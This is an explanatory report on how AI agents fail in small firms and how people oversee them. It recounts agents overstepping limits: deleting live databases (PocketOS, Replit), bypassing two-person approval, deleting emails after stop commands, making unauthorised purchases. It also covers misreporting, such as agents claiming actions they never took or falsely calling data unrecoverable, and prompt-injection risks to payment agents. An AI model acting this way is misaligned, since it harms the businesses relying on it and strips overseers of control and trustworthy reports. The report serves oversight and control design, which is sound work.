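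The café's results had not recovered by the autumn. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the language model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

These trials don't clearly show how much newer models have improved. Project Vend made steady profits in late 2025, while Andon Market started with a more recent Claude model and lost money. But Andon Market had to pay for a lease and employees, while Project Vend sold from a refrigerator in a building full of willing customers. Developers have released stronger models since both shops opened, so the early mistakes of Luna and Mona are weak evidence of how the newer models would perform. The agents' memory problems may be easier to fix than their willingness to believe customers, since an ordinary stock system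 can supply a missing record.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental firms, mostly in car hire, to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day. The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing software, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls the best model then on sale.

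According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a mismatch between credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. To get past this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With a single command to Railway, it then deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds.

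Nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the agent power over live data. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete a volume. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a key to particular operations or environments. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab instead describes keys that cover only one project or workspace, but he concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, the agent had much wider authority than Crane, a software founder, believed.

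Several limits were missing, and some of them were another company's responsibility. The key granted too much access. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it. PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless asked, but no software outside the model enforced this.

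Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect vehicles, and the car hire firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from card payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway held other backups off-site and had recovered the data by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. Early accounts of permanent loss, including Crane's own, predate the recovery.

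The car hire firms are more like the garden centre than PocketOS is. They had not chosen the agent and had no say over its permissions, and many may not have known it existed. They could keep working because some evidence of their bookings existed outside PocketOS's system. A non-technical firm can be exposed to an agent through its suppliers even if it never buys one, and copies of its own bookings or ledger may then be the only protection it controls.

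Much of the press coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as evidence of what went wrong. But a language model will produce a fluent explanation when asked, whether or not it describes what caused the action. An earlier case shows the danger of relying on such explanations. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to founder Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives. According to Jack Vanlightly, the agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

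### The television season that an agent may not have deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. They said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited programmes, and that the agent had erased hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said that it knew nothing about any AI.

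TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports that the investigation found no AI involvement and that TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have had to re-edit the season, and the launch has moved to 2027.

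If an agent was on the server, no published account establishes what it was there to do or which permissions it held. The present evidence is too weak to count the case as an agent failure. TV4's denial does not fully settle the matter either, because the server belonged to the production company and the broadcaster has not published its evidence. The missing safeguard was a working backup on a separate system, which would have saved the edit from either a careless person or an agent.

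Smaller firms are less likely to be able to investigate a dispute like this. When a file disappears from a system that both staff and an agent can change, people may blame the agent because it is new, or blame a colleague because the agent's vendor denies responsibility. If the agent uses an employee's login, the system's records may not show which of them made the change.

### Payments, purchases and customer records

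None of these cases involved a supplier's invoice, but prompt injection makes invoice fraud a plausible risk for any agent that both reads messages from strangers and releases payments. If the agent obeyed a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, the next payment to that supplier would go to a criminal. The ledger would still show the right supplier and amount, so the firm might learn of the theft only when the supplier asked for its money.

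In one financial case that Wang and colleagues take from a public incident database, an attacker got into the control panel of an agent that traded cryptocurrency and gave it deceptive instructions to move funds. The agent transferred 55.5 units of the currency ether, worth about $106,200, before anyone noticed the pending instructions. It could send money from the wallet without a second person's approval. A filter for suspicious emails would not have helped, because the attacker used the panel through which the agent normally received its orders. The database's title for the entry describes the prompts as "alleged" and the agent as "purported".

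In the other, an agent that performed reconciliations for a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. It was permitted to do this without approval, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Nobody can undo such an export in the way that Railway recovered a database. Wang and colleagues do not name the firm, and the evidence for both cases is much thinner than for PocketOS, where the customer and the hosting company each published an account.

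A journalist asked Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen without authorisation, charging about $31 to the journalist's saved card. Nothing made the agent stop between finding a product and paying for it. In a firm's purchasing, the same mistake could involve a much larger order, such as a pallet of compost.

### How the chance to intervene closed

Wang and colleagues collected incidents to find out what people could do when an agent went wrong. They searched two public databases holding 3,754 records and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and one incident could count under several. They also coded each incident for the system's autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes. At high autonomy, the system leads and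 people delegate, approve or observe.

Of the 695 incidents, 242 involved high autonomy. The definition of an agent covers more than language models with software tools, and the collection includes chatbots, voice assistants and a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens after an error.

| What failed after the error | Incidents | Of which high autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
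|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before the error affected later steps or other people | 152 | 38 | A coding agent reversed a login check, and more than 170 applications went live with the fault |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | The deletion at PocketOS |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and could not | 42 | 17 | An agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
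| Nobody could undo the damage or put it right | 42 | 20 | An agent clearing temporary files erased a whole section of a disk, bypassing the recycle bin |

The second row is the most lopsided, with 54 of its 60 incidents at high autonomy. Sometimes the agent acted too fast for anyone to intervene. At PocketOS, even an expert overseer could not have read and cancelled the command in nine seconds. In the case of the 45,000 records, the lack of any point at which the agent had to wait mattered more than its speed. Similarly, the garden centre's bookkeeper would have little chance to stop an instant bank transfer, but she could stop a payment scheduled for next Thursday if she checked the list before then.

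Noticing a mistake as it happened was not always enough to stop it. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, saw an agent begin to delete her email inbox in bulk. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then, more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted. Her stop commands went through the same channel as her other instructions, so they worked only if the agent acted on them. A bookkeeper who types "stop" into a chat window may face the same problem, and needs to know beforehand how to cut off the agent's access to the bank.

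An approval step can also fail when an agent has a person's access rights. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's task of fixing a bug, along with that engineer's elevated access. Changes to the live system normally required two people to agree, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A small firm could create the same risk by connecting an agent through the owner's login, since the owner can usually approve everything.

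Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a firm sets up the agent as well as on the model. The cases support this. The delay that Railway added would have given PocketOS two days to cancel the deletion, even if the same model had made the same mistake. But Wang and colleagues did not test the idea by running one model under different arrangements, which they recommend that others do. They also point out that the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from recent years, so part of the contrast may reflect newer products and changing press interest.

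The counts cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. They are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that qualified. If that share held for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those in the two databases.

A larger gap comes from errors that never reach a database. Public reports over-represent dramatic losses, consumer products and events that English-language journalists cover, and a firm that catches an agent's error before it does harm has little reason to publicise it. Errors that nobody notices are even less likely to appear. If the garden centre's agent enters the wrong tax code on every bill for compost, the mistake can be reported only once someone at the firm, or a tax inspector, notices it.

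## Can people without technical training notice an agent's mistakes?

If an agent enters the wrong tax code on a garden centre's compost bills, no warning appears, so the error will remain until someone looks closely at an entry that seems finished. In experiments, people supervising agents readily catch errors that trigger a warning but miss many of the others, often while feeling sure of their work. Most of these experiments used programmers or employees of technology companies, so the results apply less directly to a bookkeeper who checks an agent's work between phone calls.

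### Why attention lapses

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on that research to explain why people who check agents miss mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose the garden centre's agent proposes to record a kettle for the staff room as stock for sale. The bookkeeper would have put the kettle under office expenses without hesitating if she had entered the bill herself, but she clicks "Accept" because the agent has already filled in a suggestion.

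Complacency means watching a system less closely after it has worked well. After six months without a wrong payment, the bookkeeper checks only the total on Friday's payment list, and a duplicate bill for £90 goes through. She never read the line for that bill, so she did not defer to the agent about it. The auditors and directors in Ashraf's study of listed companies may have become complacent in a similar way.

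Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for consent so often that people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The bookkeeper would face the same difficulty if a prompt read "Update supplier record 417?" when the agent was about to change the bank account that the pot supplier is paid into.

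In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a system becomes able to do more, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over when it fails, often in the hardest cases. Suppose the agent matches every bill for two years and then stops at one in euros with a partial credit and a disputed delivery charge. The bookkeeper has to sort it out, although she hasn't matched even a simple bill in those two years.

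### What 113 people let through

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of people like the garden centre's owner, though it did not involve bookkeeping. Its analysis covered 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and some clearing up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages. Whenever the agent asked for consent, a plain-language description gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

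One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, which they should have questioned. The difference between the two rates shows that they were not approving everything blindly.

Users may welcome some overreach, so it is not quite the same as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might want. Without that call, the share of overreach they approved falls to 32%. Some of the other approvals may also have come from participants who like airport lounges, rather than from inattention. Preference is less likely to explain why 12 of the 34 approved permanent deletion.

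For a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It allowed eight necessary ones without asking and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every request. If approval fatigue had been the main problem, fewer prompts should have helped. But 18 prompts in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a bookkeeper would handle dozens of requests over a morning.

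A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. Yan did not establish why they approved more than the others. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the people who approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the screened group was not.

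Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who blocked the least. An owner who feels in control of an agent may therefore still be letting many of its mistakes through.

These participants were supervising a fictional traveller's day, with no real money at stake. The garden centre's bookkeeper has dealt with the same suppliers for years, so she would know much more when judging a request to pay one of them. She would also have less time to think about it than a participant who is paid to concentrate on the task.

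### Silent errors behind a passing check

Yan's participants were given a description of an action and had to judge whether it was appropriate. With a silent error, the overseer must first notice that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting errors in a coding agent's work.

The study's 36 participants all knew at least some Python, a programming language. Each used the agent to write six short programs, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a fault that made it fail an automatic check, and one with a silent error that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that a program could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

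In one task, which will be familiar to any bookkeeper, the software had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers also traced how far each attempt at checking got.

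| What the participant did with a silent error | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the error, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Participants made an extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain these results. Many of the checks could not have exposed the error. Some participants reran the supplied example, and others asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it.

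Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of missed errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the silent error unresolved, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on tasks with silent errors fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 in the second round, although participants had by then seen the results of their first three solutions.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught it. They had some sense of when they were checking more carefully than usual, but not of whether they had checked enough. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent part of the extra time fixing the error.

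When the automatic check failed, a comment described the fault, and participants had little trouble finding it. Seeing a failure seems to have made them briefly more attentive. They resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

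The overall rate also depended heavily on which errors the researchers had planted. Participants resolved 75% of the errors about refunds but only 8% of those in another task. A bookkeeper also can't try out a payment the way a programmer can run code repeatedly before anyone relies on it. But the bookkeeper has a bank statement and a delivery note that don't come from the agent, and the participants had no such records.

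### A clearer display and the same misses

If people choose poor checks, a better display of the agent's work might help them choose good ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that uses a web browser in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies of 12 people, who all worked at a large technology company and had some knowledge of agents.

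In the first study, participants used an ordinary display that listed the agent's steps beside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who ordered a pizza and some side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

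None of this required technical knowledge, and a parent who had recently taken children to the aquarium might have done better than the technology workers.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked "reasonable". An owner could make the same mistake with a report that lists sensible steps, such as reading the invoice, finding the order, comparing the delivery and paying the bill, even though the agent misread the delivery note.

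For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display with links to the evidence and compared it with the ordinary display. With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds to find errors, down from 271. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

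The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from two fewer false alarms, although the study was small and a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The new display also repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement.

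A firm choosing between products should therefore be wary of a display that only makes checking feel easier. The bookkeeper could test a display by giving the agent a few bills she knows are wrong and seeing whether the display helps a colleague find them.

### Which failures people expect to miss

Errors planted in laboratory studies may not resemble the ones agents make in use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints. They collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit forums about AI, and used a language model to help find and sort the failures. Their classification, MANDATE, has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups.

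It covers failures in how an agent goes about its work, but not cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. Only 4,367 of the posts described a failure in how the agent worked. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15% of the instances), ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected course of the work (12%) or reported doing something it had not done (10%).

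The researchers then showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users of agents, who rated five kinds of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The kinds they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice. The correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

People expected to miss some severe failures, including an agent bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and misreporting its own actions. At the garden centre, an agent might report that it had requested a credit note for the broken pots when it had not, and the report would look exactly like a true one. Flattery from an agent is easy to notice and seldom loses people money.

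Nobody in the study had to find a failure, so the results show only what users expect, not what they catch. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind of failure, and 45% of the participants were software engineers. The link between how severe a failure seems and how hard it is to notice may also come partly from the question itself, since people could reasonably rate a hidden failure as more severe because it has longer to do harm.

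Participants who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. But people can only report the failures they noticed, so the "no experience" group may include some who experienced a failure without knowing it.

Memory was also a poor guide to whether an agent had made mistakes. When the researchers asked participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific, relevant failure. After reading the scenarios, participants collectively recognised all 23 kinds of failure from experience. If the owner of the garden centre says the agent has never gone wrong, it may be only that nothing comes to mind. It would be more productive to ask whether the agent has ever reported sending an email that never arrived.

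### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Most of these results describe people who had only recently started using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at noticing mistakes as they continue to oversee an agent.

Their argument begins with the overseer's workload. She has to do her own task, follow what the agent is doing, foresee the consequences and approve individual steps, all faster than she can read. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is correct. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that used to keep her in practice, so she has fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare explanations. As her skill and her knowledge of what is going on decline, she becomes less able to notice the next mistake.

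Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agents themselves worse, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour models that produce more of it, which would make careful checking even rarer. They present this as a danger and do not show that it is already happening.

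In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a longer plan. They think better tools and explanations will help but won't solve the problem, because using an explanation requires the judgement that has weakened. The unchanged number of misses in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is consistent with this view. To those who hope that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, Mitchell and colleagues answer that firms need oversight of the agents they have now.

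The argument combines a claim about attention, which can lapse within minutes, with a claim about skill, which takes months or years to fade. The evidence is better for the lapse in attention. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 engineering and computing students judged an AI system's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each video, they chose whether they would reject the system's help with a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully. The odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each video, even after controlling for how much trust the students reported.

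The students still rarely chose full delegation (12% of choices), and they chose verification 59% of the time. They were also only reporting what they intended to do, and choosing "verify" on a form takes less effort than verifying.

The claim about skill rests mostly on studies of people using AI to do work, not of people supervising it. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A bookkeeper who stopped matching bills would probably lose some of her skill at it, and the same worry came up in the interviews about office bots. But an hour-long experiment cannot show such a loss, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed overseers in a small firm for a year or two.

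In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, people who had already supervised an agent through three tasks improved from resolving 28% of silent errors to resolving 51%. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the tasks. It may have come from practice, or from learning between rounds how well the earlier solutions had done.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also found a benefit from supervision on websites designed to manipulate people, for instance by making the costly option easy to choose. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. However, they also focused on the path the agent was taking and saw less of the rest of the page. A bookkeeper who follows an agent's work closely may likewise catch a strange step but miss a cheaper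 supplier that the agent never considered.

These results suggest that the slogan is too strong. Supervising an agent can sharpen people when errors are visible or when they later learn what they missed. The garden centre's bookkeeper seldom learns which of last month's bills she should have refused, because nobody tells her. Lacking that feedback and no longer doing the underlying work may wear overseers down more than overseeing does. Measures that keep staff alert could address both problems.

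### Which expertise matters

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Programming was the subject of the work in that study, so the equivalent for an agent that pays bills is knowing how bills, deliveries and refunds should fit together. The result does not show that the garden centre needs a programmer. Applying it to bookkeeping is speculative, though the browser studies lend some support, since people who worked for a technology company still missed errors about aquarium tickets.

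Evidence from accounting is more limited but more direct. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, working with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The software suggests how to classify each transaction and gives a confidence score. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, users closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and the more experienced accountants gained the most. But accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions on uncertain transactions, which would let errors into the books.

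Accounts of the research differ on how firmly it establishes why experience helps. Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, reports that senior accountants step in when the score drops, while junior staff more often accept even suggestions flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan offers this only as a possible explanation. CFO Dive quotes the researchers, who write that less experienced accountants "may" follow the software when its score is low, or make too little use of its suggestions.

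The software in that study helps with a single judgement and gives a confidence score. An agent that handles the whole bill may give no score, so the experience that helps an accountant respond to a low one may be less useful.

Accountants can find unflagged errors too, if they have something to compare the work with. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on the working papers in which auditors record their checks. Auditors compared the agents' papers with ones that other auditors had completed, and repeated some of the procedures. They found that some agents had added figures to a table without considering how this affected the column total. Some had confirmed what customers owed by consulting a report prepared by the client instead of independent evidence, such as a bank statement. Others lacked the information a procedure required and filled in the paper with whatever was available,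 instead of recording that they could not complete the procedure.

A competent bookkeeper would recognise these faults, but she would rarely have a correct set of papers to compare them with, and repeating the work removes much of the reason for buying an agent. Delivery notes, bank statements and suppliers' statements are partial substitutes. She could use them to catch a bill paid for pots that never arrived, but not compost entered under the wrong tax code, because the bank statement would show the same payment either way.

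Research on whether people without technical training can notice an agent's mistakes has barely begun. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes rules for dividing accounting decisions between a person and an AI system, but lists as its main limitation that there is no evidence yet on whether the rules help people. A direct test would require planting errors in an agent's invoices and counting how many a working bookkeeper finds during routine work.

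Noticing a problem and correcting it may also require different knowledge. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once in each of four scenarios by sending the robot to a new location. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, usually because they saw the robot stall or head for an obstacle. But the robot did not cover significantly more area after their help than it did on its own. Intermediate and experienced operators did improve on the robot's own performance.

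Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts, averaging 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, while intermediates averaged 4.2. There were only five experts, and work on a tunnel is very different from bookkeeping. Still, the owner of the garden centre could easily do something similar by noticing that the agent has ordered compost twice and typing an instruction that leads it to cancel both orders. The owner already knows enough about the business to stop the agent and phone the supplier instead.

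## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

The owner of the garden centre can cancel a second compost order only after noticing it, and people who supervise agents miss many errors. It is safer to decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking, so that the mistakes nobody notices are small or easy to reverse. A manager can make most of these decisions without knowing how the agent works.

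### Four facts a manager already knows

For any action, the manager needs to know how much money is at stake, whether the firm can undo the action, whether it already deals with the other party, and how soon someone would notice a mistake. Published frameworks rely on similar facts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists criticality (how serious a failure would be), verifiability and reversibility among the task features that matter in delegation. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that firms consider the effect of an error, how quickly the harm could spread and how hard the error might be to detect.

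The amount is the easiest of these facts to look up, but it can mislead about risk. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing, yet it can misdirect payments for weeks before anyone notices. An unwanted £400 order of compost is less dangerous because the owner is likely to notice the delivery and can often cancel or return the order.

One worrying fact should therefore be enough to bring in a person, even if the other three are reassuring. For example, a £60 bill from an unknown company is a minor expense, but a fraudster may send a small bill first to see whether anyone questions it.

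The garden centre's boundary might look like this, with amounts that another firm would set differently.

| Action | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | The agent may never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Pay a known supplier up to £500 if the order, delivery note and invoice agree | Any larger payment, any mismatch, and the first payment to a new supplier | Pay an account that is not on the supplier list |
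| Add a supplier | Collect the details and prepare a draft record | Adding the record to the supplier list, once someone has confirmed that the company is real | Enter the supplier's bank details |
| Change bank details | Report the request to the bookkeeper and hold payments to that supplier | Releasing the held payments, after the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier on a number already on file | Edit the details |
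| Reorder stock | Reorder the usual items from the usual supplier, up to £300 a week, if no order for them is open | New products, larger quantities and seasonal stock | Order from a company that is not on the supplier list |
| Sign a contract | Summarise the terms and list the renewal dates | Sending questions or proposed changes to the other party | Sign, accept or renew |

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a purchasing agent. The agent places routine reorders without asking, but it sends a multi-year exclusive contract to the head of purchasing, who sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that stopped the agent. The garden centre's bookkeeper would also need to know why the agent had sent her a bill. She would know where to look if the request read "Delivery note shows 180, invoice shows 200" instead of just "Approve £1,840?"

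To choose the £500 figure, she can sort recent bills by size. Suppose the garden centre pays 120 bills a month, totalling £75,000, and 90 of them are for £500 or less, totalling £18,000. A £500 limit would let the agent pay three quarters of the bills without asking, but about three quarters of the money would still need her consent, including the £1,656 payment for the pots.

The table treats drafting a supplier record and activating it as separate permissions, even though the agent may do both on the same screen. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) argues for this separation because an agent that performs well at one step may fail at the next, however similar the steps look. The article distinguishes what an agent is capable of from what it has the authority to do. An agent's skill at drafting emails to suppliers does not show that it should send them.

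Holmström proposes that firms keep a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one process. The full template requires signatures from a technical reviewer and from someone in risk, legal, compliance or security before an agent may act alone. A firm with fourteen employees has neither, but it can still fill in the entries that need no specialist, such as the permitted and prohibited actions, when the agent must stop, who can suspend it, and when the firm will review the arrangement.

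### Keeping supplier details apart from payments

An agent that can edit supplier details should not also be able to release payments. Suppose a fraudster writes to the garden centre, posing as the pot supplier, and gives false bank details. An agent with both permissions could change the details and pay the fraudster without anyone else being involved. If only the bookkeeper can change the details, the fraudster has to fool her too, and she can phone the supplier to check.

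Dividing the two jobs between two agents gives weaker protection. The principle, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces to accounting, is that a person cannot approve their own request. According to an analysis quoted in the paper, agents can get around this "by routing through each other". Two agents that run on the same model may also be deceived by the same email, much as the AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive in Project Vend shared many blind spots.

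The limits need similar protection. COSO recommends that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve its output. In its example of an agent that posts matched items to the accounts, more than one person must approve a change to the threshold for automatic posting. At the garden centre, the owner could set the limits at the bank while the bookkeeper approves payments. The agent should be unable to change its limits or the supplier list, since a rule that allows payments only to listed suppliers gives no protection if the agent can add suppliers.

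An owner who works alone has nobody to share these duties with, but can still keep supplier details out of the agent's reach.

### Limits in the instructions and limits at the bank

The garden centre can set its £500 limit in two ways. It can write "never pay more than £500 without asking" in the agent's instructions, or it can have the bank, card company or accounting system refuse larger payments. An external limit like this holds whatever the model generates, but the model has to apply a written instruction each time, and may misread it, lose track of it or accept an argument for an exception.

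*Agent Contracts* (2026) calls these soft and hard enforcement. With soft enforcement, the agent's instructions state its budget, but it may overspend anyway. With hard enforcement, separate software tracks the agent's usage and stops it at the limit. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) adds that a model told to follow a policy can still bypass it if the model also controls the payment. PocketOS had only a written instruction against destructive commands when its agent deleted the live database.

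In an experiment with purchasing assistants, models followed such instructions unevenly. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told twelve models about an environmental rule for purchases above $1,000 and asked them to recommend a printer toner supplier. The cheapest compliant supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest non-compliant one charged $2,800. Across several wordings of the rule and sizes of fine, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

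Part of that spread is reasonable, because one of the wordings said that the rule was not mandatory. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. But in one version, the instructions mentioned the rule without commanding anything and described a small fine as unlikely. When an employee in that version added that the purchase was urgent, no model complied in more than 9% of trials. Most of the models were small or are now dated, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. This susceptibility to urgency still matters to small firms, because employees and fraudsters alike commonly write things like "we need this today."

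There is also evidence for checks outside the model. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks on a simulated payment agent. With the model alone, the agent made 140 payments to forbidden recipients in 76,842 runs. It made none in 69,297 runs where separate software checked each payment first. Uchibeke's company develops such checks. The software tested only whether the rules allowed a payment, so it could miss an incorrect bill from an approved supplier.

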